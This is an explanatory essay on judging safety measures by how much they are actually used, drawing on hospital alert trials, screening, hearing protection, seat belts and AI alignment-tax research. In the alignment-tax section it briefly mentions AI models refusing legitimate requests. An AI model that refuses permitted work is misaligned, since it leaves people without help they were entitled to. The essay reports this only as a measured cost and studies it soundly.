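# Measuring safety interventions by realized use rather than benchmark performance

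## What does it mean to judge a safety measure by its realized use?

A safety measure is anything added to a system or workflow to prevent harm, such as an alert, an approval step, a filter or a policy under which an AI model refuses certain requests. Developers usually judge a measure by how it performs in a test. Judging it by realized use means looking at how often people keep it switched on, act on it or work around it in their everyday work. Hospital researchers have studied this for decades, because a warning doesn't help a patient if everyone ignores it. The question also matters to AI developers, because many of their safeguards make systems slower to use, more expensive or less capable.

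A safety measure can perform well on a test without clearly improving outcomes in use, as happened in a trial at a children's hospital in Nashville. Walker, French and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*, evaluated a statistical model that estimates each day how likely a young inpatient is to develop a blood clot. In the control group, the model flagged 86% of the hospitalizations in which a clot developed and correctly left 90% of the rest unflagged. In the intervention group, a blood specialist read the records of flagged patients and, where appropriate, phoned or visited the ward to recommend a preventive blood thinner. The ward teams followed that advice in 74 of 287 cases. Clots developed in 77 of 8,717 hospitalizations in the intervention group and 58 of 8,710 in the control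 group, a difference that chance could explain.

Clots occurred in 7 of the 74 patients whose teams followed the advice and in 9 of the 213 whose teams declined it. The treated patients had started at somewhat higher risk, and after adjusting for this Walker and colleagues found no difference between the groups. With only 74 treated patients, we can't determine whether full compliance would have prevented clots, so we can't conclude that the system failed because doctors were reluctant to follow it. But an accurate model produced no measurable benefit in the trial, and doctors did not act on three quarters of the advice based on it.

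### The thesis and its rival

The case for judging safety measures by realized use is that a weaker measure people use can protect more than a stronger one they ignore. Suppose one alert could prevent 40% of some harm and staff act on it 90% of the time. It prevents 36% of the harm. Another alert could prevent 80%, but staff act on it 25% of the time, so it prevents 20%. In a version of this claim for AI, *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on shaping a model's behavior through its early training data, holds that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique when it is simple to add and does little to reduce the model's general capabilities. The paper offers this as advice to researchers and does not test it.

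A rival view accepts that a measure's benefit depends on both its strength and its use, but denies that this should guide design. Its proponents argue that institutions can mandate use later, or designers can engineer it, but wider use won't make a weak measure stronger. They would therefore build the strongest measure first and work on uptake second.

There is good evidence that design can change how often a safety measure is used. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) showed neurology clinicians warnings from a suicide risk model in one of two ways, chosen at random: a pop-up that interrupted their work or a quiet notice in a side panel. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice. Both groups had the same model, so the tenfold difference came from presentation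 alone. However, clinicians documented an assessment in only 63 of the 121 pop-up visits in which they had chosen to screen, so their decisions overstate how much documented screening took place. No patient in either group had a recorded suicidal episode in the following 30 days, so the trial could not show whether the extra screening protected anyone.

This kind of engineering also has a drawback. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), pop-ups can prompt immediate action but risk alert fatigue, where people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an institution where 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, and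 the average override rate for the remaining alerts was still 75%.

Some designers decide against measures that could raise use because of the disruption they might cause. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Berlin transplant doctors received a score for the risk that a patient's kidney graft would fail within a year. The score was highly accurate, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All but one of the doctors reported using it in 30% of visits or fewer, and patients were no more likely to recall a conversation about what would happen after losing the graft. The team decided against adding alerts because several doctors thought the score irrelevant to their daily work and alerts might have disrupted that work. Designers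 can raise use, as the rival view holds, but it is a separate question whether they can do so easily and without reducing the attention that other warnings need.

### The terms

The clot trial supplies a value, or at least an instructive gap, for each of the terms that the argument needs.

| Term | Meaning | In the clot trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tested strength | The share of harms a measure prevents under test conditions, when it is on and people heed it | Unknown, but at most about 86%, the share of clots the model flagged |
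| Uptake | The share of eligible people or cases in which the measure is present and switched on | 490 of 974 flagged hospitalizations (50%), since the specialists did not review records on weekends or holidays |
| Adherence | The share of a measure's warnings or recommendations that people act on | 74 of 287 (26%) |
| Override | A recorded decision to proceed against a warning or recommendation, which may be right or wrong | 213 recommendations |
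| Workaround | A way of getting the task done that avoids the measure without openly refusing it | None reported |
| Realized use | How far people keep the measure on, heed it and do not work around it in real conditions | About 13% (50% × 26%) |
| Realized protection | The harm a measure prevents in practice, after non-use, workarounds and departures to other systems | No detectable reduction in clots |

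Tested strength is easy to overstate. The 86% is the model's sensitivity, the share of eventual clots that it flagged. Preventing a clot also requires that the patient can safely take a blood thinner and that the drug works. The specialists judged 203 of the 490 patients they reviewed unsuitable for the drug, some because of bleeding risk or extreme prematurity. The share of clots that could have been prevented was therefore lower than 86%, perhaps much lower. The 13% for realized use is also an estimate, based on the assumption that unreviewed patients would have been suitable for treatment as often as reviewed ones.

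An override rate also doesn't distinguish sound refusals from careless ones. Some ward teams said they declined because the child was about to go home, or because a central line (a catheter in a large vein, and a common source of clots) was likely to come out within a day. Some of those refusals may have been good medicine. A workaround leaves no record of a refusal. For example, a doctor might agree on the phone to start the drug and then never order it.

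Strength and use can also interact, so multiplying them can mislead. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined a widely sold model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals let staff mute its alerts for a while. When the calculation included muting, the model's AUC dropped to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered early false alarms, which staff would mute. The muting then hid later alerts that mattered, making the warnings that still got through less accurate.

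### Efficacy, effectiveness and RE-AIM

Medicine has older terms for this distinction. *From Evidence-Based Research to Practice-Based Evidence*, a study of a workplace health program, defines efficacy as what an intervention achieves under optimal conditions and effectiveness as what it achieves in real-world situations. A drug trial measures efficacy when it enrolls motivated patients and reminds them to take their pills. The drug's effectiveness is how well it works when prescribed to everyone who might benefit, including people who forget to take it. Healthcare Economist's *How to use the RE-AIM framework to evaluate public health interventions* (2024) expresses effectiveness as efficacy times implementation.

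RE-AIM is the best-known attempt to get evaluators to consider both how well a program works and how much it is used. In *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions*, Glasgow, Vogt and Boles (1999) proposed that a program's effect on a population depends on five things. Reach is the share of the target population that takes part, and how closely participants resemble non-participants. Efficacy is the effect on outcomes, including harmful effects. Adoption is the share of settings, such as clinics or workplaces, that take up the program. Implementation is how faithfully their staff deliver it, and at what cost. Maintenance is whether the program and its effects last.

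Each dimension gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall impact is the product:

Impact = R × E × A × I × M

Because the formula multiplies the five dimensions, a program that scores 0.8 on all of them has an impact of 0.33, and one with perfect efficacy and 0.5 on everything else has an impact of 0.06. However, the formula should not carry too much weight. NCCMT's *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives*, a summary by a Canadian center for public health methods, notes that the precise relations among the dimensions are unknown, that equal weighting is an assumption, and that the framework has not been tested for validity or reliability. The list of dimensions is more useful than the score. Reach, in particular, includes who is missing, which a bare uptake figure omits. This matters because a measure that covers 90% of people protects rather little if most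 of the danger is among the other 10%.

Evaluation habits have changed slowly. Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs*, complained that medical and public health decisions still relied heavily on efficacy. Twenty years later, *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a review of AI warning systems for intensive care, found a similar problem. Developers commonly reported AUCs between 0.81 and 0.99 but reported false-alert rates inconsistently, and only a small subset of studies tested a model in a real clinical workflow.

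### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

RE-AIM counts how many people use a program. It has less to offer on how they use it, and for machines that advise or act on a person's behalf the standard account is the one that Parasuraman and Riley gave in 1997. Use, in their scheme, is an operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance: the operator stops monitoring, or follows the machine when it is wrong. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse is the work of designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for what this does to human performance. (In AI safety "misuse" usually means malicious use, so "over-reliance" is the clearer name for their second category.)

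They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who forget how rare the danger is. The clot model is an example, since clots occurred in fewer than 1% of hospitalizations. Of the 932 hospitalizations the model flagged in the control group, 50 involved a clot and 882 did not. Its 86% sensitivity and 90% specificity look excellent in a paper, but it raised almost eighteen false alarms for every true one. Doctors who learn from experience that such warnings are usually wrong have reason to discount them.

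The category of abuse bears directly on the rival view. A hospital that responds to low adherence by making an alert compulsory raises use on paper. But if the alert is mostly wrong, the order may lead staff to click reflexively, or to obey when they should object. Parasuraman and Riley expected that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse in this way.

### What an AI safety benchmark measures

A safety benchmark for an AI model is a fixed set of prompts or cases and a rule for grading the answers. Testers run the model on each case, grade its answers and report a rate, such as the share of dangerous requests it refused. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a typical careful benchmark. The researchers gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and compared its advice with the correct level of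 urgency. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies, for instance an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for a patient who needed to go to an emergency department.

That is valuable to know, and greater uptake would not fix it. But the test involved no real patients. Some variations changed what the patient reported, such as relatives playing down the symptoms, but the test could not show what a patient would do next. A real patient might ignore the advice, rephrase the question to get a more welcome answer, consult another chatbot or go to hospital anyway. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of a checking tool called AI Consult in Nairobi clinics, calls the distance between a model's capabilities and its real-world implementation the "model-implementation gap". CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown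 University, has urged testers to evaluate people and AI working together before release, instead of measuring the AI alone against a performance standard.

### The alignment tax

Much of the reason people might avoid an AI safeguard is its alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the loss of performance, speed, money or convenience that comes with making an AI system safer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the narrowest definition, a model's score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the score falls from 70 points to 67, the tax is 3 points.

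In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, separates the performance tax from a development tax (researchers' time, computing, payments to human raters) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). He also converts lost performance into money. If the safer model needs 20% more computation per answer to regain its old score, the tax is 20%. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

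The alignment tax can be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) gave models of several sizes a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On two programming tests, the small models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did better. InstructGPT is an even clearer case, because people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests the term "alignment subsidy" for such gains. The size and even the sign of the tax depend on what one measures, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. Standard tests also miss some of what users experience. Leike notes that a model that refuses legitimate requests is less useful in a way that its benchmark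 scores may not show.

High alignment taxes hinder adoption because developers may decline to build a safeguard in and customers may decline to accept it. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry reports two responses distinguished by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and the other is to reduce it. Reducing the tax is close to the thesis, while getting developers to accept it is close to the rival view that use can come later by agreement or decree.

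### Where the hospital comparison stops

Evidence from decision aids applies only partly to AI safeguards. A doctor who dismisses a clot warning and the people who designed it both want to prevent clots. The doctor probably dismisses it because of doubt, haste or better information, and a more accurate or better-timed warning may change that decision. Users share the goal of some AI safeguards too. For example, a prompt that asks a programmer to confirm before a coding agent deletes files protects the programmer's own work.

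By contrast, a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen protects strangers, possibly from the user, who bears all the inconvenience and gets little of the benefit. The user may have no option to override the filter, so adherence in the hospital sense barely applies. They can still work around it or switch to a system with weaker safeguards (displacement). Averages also mislead here. If 99% of users never bypass the filter but the remaining 1% includes everyone who meant harm, realized use will look excellent even though the filter may provide almost no protection.

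## When does a weaker measure that is used protect more than a stronger one that is not?

If a measure prevents a share *e* of some harm when people heed it, and people heed it in a share *u* of cases, then it averts *u* × *e* of the harm. That is how the weaker of the two alerts described earlier (40% strength, 90% use) came out ahead of the stronger one (80% strength, 25% use). Comparing the two products gives the break-even. The weaker measure averts more when

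use of strong ÷ use of weak < strength of weak ÷ strength of strong

The weaker alert is half as strong as the other, so the stronger one needs half as much use, or 45%, to match it. Even if staff always acted on the weaker alert, it would avert at most 40%. Once they act on the stronger alert more than half the time, promoting the weaker one cannot make it avert as much.

### Cancer screening and sleep apnea

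Bowel cancer screening is an example of this trade-off. Colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, detects cancers and their precursors more reliably than a stool test for hidden blood, but patients have to clear out their bowels first. In *Effect of invitation to colonoscopy versus faecal immunochemical test screening*, Castells, Quintero and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 57,000 Spaniards aged 50 to 69 to be invited to either one colonoscopy or a stool test every two years. Of those invited to the stool test, 39.9% took part in some kind of screening, compared with 31.8% of those invited to colonoscopy. Within ten years, bowel cancer had killed 60 people in the stool-test group (0.24%) and 55 in the colonoscopy group (0.22%).

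The stool test was no worse than colonoscopy by the trial's own standard, but that standard was lenient. It allowed the death rate to be up to 0.16 percentage points higher with the stool test, a gap equal to nearly three quarters of the colonoscopy group's death rate. The results are compatible with a death rate up to 0.10 points higher under the stool test. The trial is decent evidence that wider use can roughly make up for lower strength, but it doesn't show that the weaker test protected more.

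Some people also switched tests, which the participation figures don't show. Brenner and Hoffmeister (2026), in *Effective Colorectal Cancer Screening*, report that 20.1% of the colonoscopy group had a colonoscopy and another 11.7% had the stool test instead, and that 39.4% of the stool-test group had the stool test and 0.5% had a colonoscopy. On these figures, the two programs avert equal harm if the stool test does about 71% as much good per person screened as a colonoscopy.

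That break-even holds only for the Spanish program. Brenner and Hoffmeister note that in an earlier trial, NordICC, colonoscopy uptake ranged from 22.9% in the Netherlands to 60.7% in Norway. Several national programs that mail the stool test to people's homes, including the Dutch one, now have uptake well over 60%. At the Dutch rates, a stool test only 40% as effective as colonoscopy would avert more cancer deaths than colonoscopy. In Norway, the same test would avert fewer even if everyone took it, because 40% is less than colonoscopy's 60.7% uptake there.

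The formula can also be used to estimate a measure's strength from its results. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's summary, *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*, people invited to colonoscopy had 19% fewer bowel cancers than the comparison group. *The potential of CT colonography for colorectal cancer screening in Japan* puts participation at 42%. Dividing 19% by 42% gives 45%, which matches the investigators' estimate of the reduction if everyone invited had gone. The match is not independent confirmation, because their method also scales up the observed effect to account for people who stayed away.

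In sleep apnea, a person's airway repeatedly closes during the night. The strongest treatment, CPAP, keeps it open by blowing air through a mask. A weaker treatment is a mouthpiece that holds the lower jaw forward. *Oral Appliances in Obstructive Sleep Apnea* compares treatments by "mean disease alleviation", which is a treatment's efficacy multiplied by the share of sleeping time for which patients wear it. In one study, the mouthpiece cut breathing interruptions by 56% and patients wore it for 91% of their sleep, so its mean disease alleviation was 51%. To match that, patients would have to use CPAP for just over half their sleep, even if it stopped every interruption while in use.

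*Effects of mandibular advancement devices vs. CPAP on blood pressure* (Cheng, Wang and Wei, 2026) pooled 14 trials of these mouthpieces. Patients had about 8 fewer breathing interruptions an hour with CPAP than with the mouthpiece, but in the three trials with electronic monitoring, they wore the mouthpiece 0.71 hours longer each night. Blood pressure was similar with both treatments, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra wear may partly explain this. Another possible explanation is that neither treatment affects blood pressure much, in which case the results would be similar however long patients wore them. The mouthpiece did not significantly lower blood pressure in comparisons with inactive treatment.

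### When strength costs use

So far strength and use have been separate numbers. A designer who tightens a measure often makes it more of a nuisance, and then use falls as strength rises. Suppose use starts at 100% for a measure too weak to bother anyone and drops by 8 percentage points for every 10 points of strength:

*u* = 1 − 0.8*e*

If 68% of people use a measure at 40% strength, it averts 27% of the harm. At full strength, 20% of people use it and it averts 20%. It averts the most harm, 31%, at 62.5% strength, when half the people use it. More generally, strengthening a measure averts more harm as long as a 1% increase in strength reduces its use by less than 1%.

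Reducing the nuisance can achieve much more than choosing the right strength. If a redesign halves the drop in use to 4 points for every 10 points of strength, the full-strength measure gets 60% use and averts 60% of the harm, so the designer no longer has any reason to weaken it. This favors the rival view, which puts strength first and uptake second, provided that such a redesign is possible. The suicide-screening trial, with its pop-up and its quiet notice, suggests that it sometimes is.

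The straight line is only an illustration. Real use may hold steady as the measure gets stronger, then collapse when people lose patience. In that case, the best strength is just below the point where use collapses, and going slightly past it would lose much of the protection.

### Thirty decibels or fifteen

Earplugs and earmuffs allow a more exact calculation, because there is a standard rule for adding up exposure to noise. Under the equal-energy rule, damage depends on the total sound energy that reaches the ear, so a noise 3 decibels (dB) louder, which carries twice the energy, does the same harm in half the time. If a protector reduces noise by *R* decibels and a worker wears it for a fraction *f* of the noisy time, the effective reduction over the whole period is

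−10 log₁₀(*f* × 10^(−*R*/10) + 1 − *f*)

The first term inside the brackets is the energy that gets through the protector, and 1 − *f* is the energy that arrives while it is off. For a 30 dB protector worn 90% of the time, the sum is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 0.101. This is an effective reduction of about 10 dB, less than the 15 dB from a 15 dB protector worn all the time.

| Share of noisy time worn | 15 dB protector | 30 dB protector |
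|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.0 dB | 30.0 dB |
| 99% | 13.8 dB | 19.6 dB |
| 97% | 12.2 dB | 15.1 dB |
| 90% | 8.9 dB | 10.0 dB |
| 50% | 2.9 dB | 3.0 dB |

The stronger protector must be worn for about 97% of the time, or all but about 15 minutes of an eight-hour shift, to match a 15 dB protector worn constantly. When both are worn for the same share of the time, the stronger one always protects more, but if that share is 90%, its advantage is only one decibel.

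This is the *u* × *e* formula in different units. Measured by the share of energy blocked, the strength of the 15 dB protector is 96.8% and that of the 30 dB one is 99.9%. Dividing the first by the second gives the 97% break-even. When two measures work almost perfectly, most of the remaining harm comes from the time they are off, so a small lapse in use outweighs a large improvement in the rating.

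Occupational-health guidance supports the same conclusion. *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, warns that a 30 dB protector gives only 15 dB if the worker takes it off for a total of 30 minutes in an eight-hour day. The equal-energy formula gives an even lower figure, 12 dB. That formula agrees exactly with *Removal of hearing protectors severely reduces protection*, an online tool from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In the tool, a 25 dB protector gives 14 dB if it comes off for two minutes in each hour, and no protector gives more than 3 dB if it is off half the time. NIOSH concludes that the best protector is the one a worker will wear willingly and consistently, but it ranks removing the noise higher. A quieter machine protects everyone nearby without requiring them to do anything.

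Neitzel and Seixas (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Hearing Protection Among Construction Workers*, recorded noise minute by minute over 557 shifts while workers noted when they wore protection. They separately tested how much noise earplugs blocked in workers' ears. The earplugs were rated at about 29 dB but blocked about 20. Workers wore protection for only 17% of the time that noise exceeded 85 dB, and the effective reduction averaged 2.7 dB. For someone who wears earplugs 17% of the time, increasing the noise they block from 20 dB to 29 dB would add less than a hundredth of a decibel to the effective reduction.

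Heavy equipment operators in that study wore protection for 59% of their loud minutes. For a 20 dB plug, the formula gives a reduction of about 4 dB at 59% use, but the operators' average reduction was 10.9 dB. Use varied almost as much as possible from shift to shift, so most operators must have worn protection either nearly all the time or hardly at all. If 59% of shifts get the full 20 dB and the rest get none, the average is close to 12 dB. The average reduction was therefore much higher than if everyone had worn protection for 59% of the time, but the operators who hardly wore it got almost no benefit.

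Hearing protection may also have the slope described above. Franks and Berger, in *Hearing Protection*, write that people whose protectors are too strong feel cut off and struggle to hear speech and warning signals, so they remove the protectors or alter them to block less noise. This usually reduces protection so much that it no longer prevents hearing loss. Partly for this reason, HSE's *Hearing protection* advises employers to avoid protectors that bring the noise at the ear below 70 dB, and it recommends a rating of 20 or less where the noise is 85 to 90 dB. None of these sources gives a measured curve of wearing time against strength, and Neitzel and Seixas offer overprotection only as a possible cause of low use. Still, the advice amounts to choosing enough protection for the noise and no more.

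### Advice that people partly follow

The *u* × *e* formula assumes that someone who ignores a measure is no worse off than if it had never existed. That can fail when decisions come in a sequence, since taking the first recommended step and skipping the second may be worse than taking neither. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this problem. A person has a habit, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and an algorithm offers advice, which is another such rule. The person follows the advice with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise falls back on habit:

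policy carried out = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

The model does not specify why people deviate, so it can describe both a doctor with private doubts and a shop or warehouse worker who overrides a recommendation to save effort. It scores each policy by its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.5, a reward counts half as much as the same reward one period earlier.

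Their first example is an abstract network of five states, but they suggest a medical reading. A doctor can keep a patient on the usual treatment, which leads after two steps to a good outcome worth 1 in every period from then on. Or the doctor can start a new treatment, which brings an early benefit of 0.1. It then leads to the same good outcome if the doctor manages it well, but to a bad outcome worth −1 per period if not. The doctor habitually uses the old treatment, and mismanages the new one if a patient is on it. The algorithm recommends starting the new treatment and managing it well.

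With a discount factor of 0.5, the good outcome is worth 0.50 at the start, so the usual treatment returns 0.50. Following all the advice adds a discounted early benefit of 0.05 and returns 0.55. If the doctor follows each piece of advice only half the time, half the patients stay on the usual treatment and get 0.50. The other half start the new treatment and get the early 0.05, but then the good and bad outcomes are equally likely and cancel out. The average is 0.275, about half of what patients would have got without the algorithm.

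In this example, the return at adherence level θ is 0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95), so the advice beats habit only when adherence is above 95%. At 90% the return is 0.455, still worse than with no advice, and it is lowest at 47.5%. A hospital that raised adherence from 10% to 45% would do harm, even though its adherence chart would look like progress.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the damage has no upper limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100% and any size of loss, there is a decision problem in which the advice would be optimal if people followed it fully, but following it at that level leaves them worse off than their habit by at least that loss. The proof uses the same network and moves the discount factor towards 1, so that a patient stuck in the bad outcome keeps losing almost forever. But the stakes grow with the loss, and in this network partial adherence never loses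 more than half of what habit would have returned, whatever the discount factor. Making the bad outcome worse, instead of longer, would remove that limit too.

These are constructed worst cases, and the losses were smaller in simulations of more ordinary problems. The size of the loss depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. In one simulation, an operator had to decide when to repair a deteriorating machine. If the operator's habit was never to repair it, advice designed for full adherence earned up to 13% less than advice suited to the operator's actual adherence. If the operator's habit was already sensible when the machine was in its worst states, the loss was at most about 4%.

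They propose choosing advice to suit the expected level of adherence. In the medical example, an algorithm that expected less than 95% adherence would recommend the usual treatment. Advice chosen this way never does worse than habit, because recommending the habit is always an option, and its return never falls as adherence rises. Raising adherence is therefore safe if the advice changes along with it, but may not be safe if the advice stays fixed. To choose such advice, an algorithm needs to know the adherence level. The algorithm in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) estimates it during use by counting how often the person follows its recommendations. The method assumes a fixed adherence level, which leaves out people who lose trust after bad advice or who comply only when complying is easy.

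Partial adherence can also help. In a second example on the same network, habit alone still returns 0.50 and the advice alone 0.55, but following the advice half the time returns 0.775. The algorithm gets the doctor to try the new treatment, and the doctor then manages it better than the algorithm would have. This cannot happen if either the advice or the habit was already the best possible policy, so a gain from departing from the advice is a sign that the advice was flawed. Even here, if the algorithm had recommended the new treatment together with the doctor's own way of managing it, following that advice half the time would have returned about 1.03.

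The simple formula, in which the overall benefit is adherence multiplied by the benefit of following the advice, holds when cases are independent. For example, a clinic might see a series of unrelated patients and make one decision about each, so that ignoring advice about one patient doesn't affect the next. An alert about a single drug order may come close to this, but a treatment plan or a long task for an AI agent may not, because one step sets up the next.

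### Where the average misleads

Even in separate cases, multiplying a measure's effectiveness by its average level of use can give the wrong answer, as it does for seat belts. The National Safety Council, an American nonprofit, puts belt use in 2024 at 91.2% and estimates that belts cut deaths among front-seat occupants of cars by 45%. Multiplying the two figures suggests that belts avert 41% of the deaths that would otherwise occur. But 48.4% of the occupants killed that year were unbelted. If people without belts had the same crashes as everyone else, they would have made up only about 15% of the dead. People without belts must therefore have been in potentially fatal crashes roughly five times as often as people with them.

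The comparison is rough because the survey and the death count cover different people. *Traffic Safety Facts Occupant Protection*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, points out that observers record front-seat belt use in daylight, which need not match use among people who crash. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Restraint Use in Potentially Fatal Crashes* (1995) avoids this problem by starting from the crashes. It counts the belted people who died and calculates how many more would have died without belts. If belts save 45% of those who would otherwise die, 55 belted deaths imply 100 potential deaths and 45 lives saved.

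With the 2024 figures, this method puts the share of potential deaths that belts averted at about 30%, compared with 41% from the simple product. The formula is still sound if *u* is the share of the potential harm that the measure covers. For belts, that share is about 66%, well below the 91% of people who buckle up. NHTSA reports 91.3% use for 2025, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

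Drivers who start wearing belts as use rises have fewer crashes than those who still refuse, a pattern Evans (1987) calls "selective recruitment" in *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use*. Early gains in use therefore protect less than one would expect, and the last few percentage points protect the most. The same process can distort estimates of how well belts protect their wearers. *Safety Belt Effectiveness*, an analysis of two sets of crash data, found that drivers in more severe crashes were less likely to be belted. Researchers who overlook this difference attribute some of the benefit of a less severe crash to the belt.

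Selection can also favor the stronger measure. The alert that could prevent 80% of some harm averts 20% if staff act on a random quarter of its warnings. If they judge well and that quarter contains 60% of the harm, it averts 48%, more than the 40% alert could avert with perfect use. In the clot trial, patients whose doctors accepted the advice had started at somewhat higher risk, which is a faint sign of such judgment.

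Attackers make averages even less useful because they look for the cases the measure misses. Suppose a company can put a strong login check, which stops 90% of break-ins, on 95% of its accounts, or a weaker one, which stops 60%, on all of them. Against intruders who pick accounts at random, the strong check stops about 86% of break-ins and the weak one 60%. Against intruders who can find the unprotected accounts, the strong check stops none. The weak check still stops 60% of these intruders at the first attempt, but only 22% if they get three independent attempts. A defender facing a persistent attacker needs a measure that is both strong and applied everywhere, and must also consider people who take their request to another system.

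Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider a hostile version of their model, in which the person disobeys at whatever moments do the most damage. They show that the best advice and the return it guarantees are the same as in the ordinary model, provided that the person follows the advice at least a fraction θ of the time in every situation. A disgruntled employee whose work a supervisor checks might meet this condition, but an outside attacker can ignore the measure completely in the one situation that matters.

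A single catastrophic failure raises a different difficulty, because an average adds up harms as if each were survivable. Suppose each laboratory in a group faces ten events that would destroy it unless a safety measure intervened. Under one policy, half the laboratories permanently adopt a measure that stops 99.9% of such events. Under the other, all of them adopt one that stops 80%. Multiplying adoption by effectiveness favors the weaker measure, 80% to 50%. Yet a laboratory using the weaker measure has only an 11% chance of surviving all ten events, while just under half the laboratories survive under the first policy.

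If a failure at one laboratory harmed everyone, as the release of a dangerous pathogen might, neither policy would be acceptable. Disaster would be certain under the first because of the unprotected half, and it would probably happen under the second even if there were only one laboratory. With a hundred potentially catastrophic events in all, a 90% chance of avoiding every one requires *u* × *e* to be about 99.9%, so strength and use must each be at least that high.

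## Why do people ignore, switch off or work around decision aids?

The calculations so far have taken the level of use as given. To raise it, a designer has to know why it is low. A more accurate aid may persuade people who got tired of false alarms to use it again, but it won't help people who never had time to read the alarm.

### False alarms

When harm is rare, most warnings from even a good alert are false alarms, as in the blood-clot trial. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 cases will end in harm. A sensitive alert flags 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones. A selective alert flags only 70% of the harmful cases but just 1% of the harmless ones.

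| In 10,000 cases | Sensitive alert | Selective alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases flagged | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Alerts in total | 1,080 | 169 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 41% |
| Share of silences that are right | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The difference in how often the alerts are right comes almost entirely from false alarms, because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If the sensitive alert flagged every harmful case, it would still be right only 9% of the time. If instead its false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, it would be right 48% of the time.

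If staff answered every alert, they would catch 20 more harmful cases with the sensitive alert than with the selective one, but they would also have to answer 911 more alerts, or about 46 for each extra case. If they can't tell true alarms from false ones, the earlier break-even rule applies, and the selective alert catches more cases whenever the response rate to the sensitive alert is less than 78% of the rate to the selective one.

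Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how much people's responses to alarms depend on the share that are true. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, filling orders while an alarm flagged containers of substandard product. The alarm always caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were bad, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. By the second half of the experiment, participants answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when at least 70% were. At a 16% answer rate, staff with the sensitive alert would catch 14 of the 100 harmful cases. They would catch as many with the selective alert by answering 21% of its warnings.

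Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring alarms was often sensible in this experiment, because participants lost as many points for reworking a good container as for missing a bad one. When fewer than half the alarms were true, they did best to ignore them all. Of the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, and people in these groups also completed more orders. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, although they couldn't tell which were true.

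Outside the laboratory, missing a real danger usually does more harm than responding to a false alarm. The sensitive alert gives 11 false alarms for every true one, so answering it is worthwhile if a miss does more than 11 times as much harm as a needless response. For the selective alert, the threshold is about 1.4 times. Staff who ignore the sensitive alert may therefore be making a mistake, or they may be weighing the effects on themselves, which include every wasted response but perhaps not the harm to someone else.

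### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm also affects what people do when it is silent. Joachim Meyer calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no precautions while it is silent "reliance". He suggested the distinction after an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students searched for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end.

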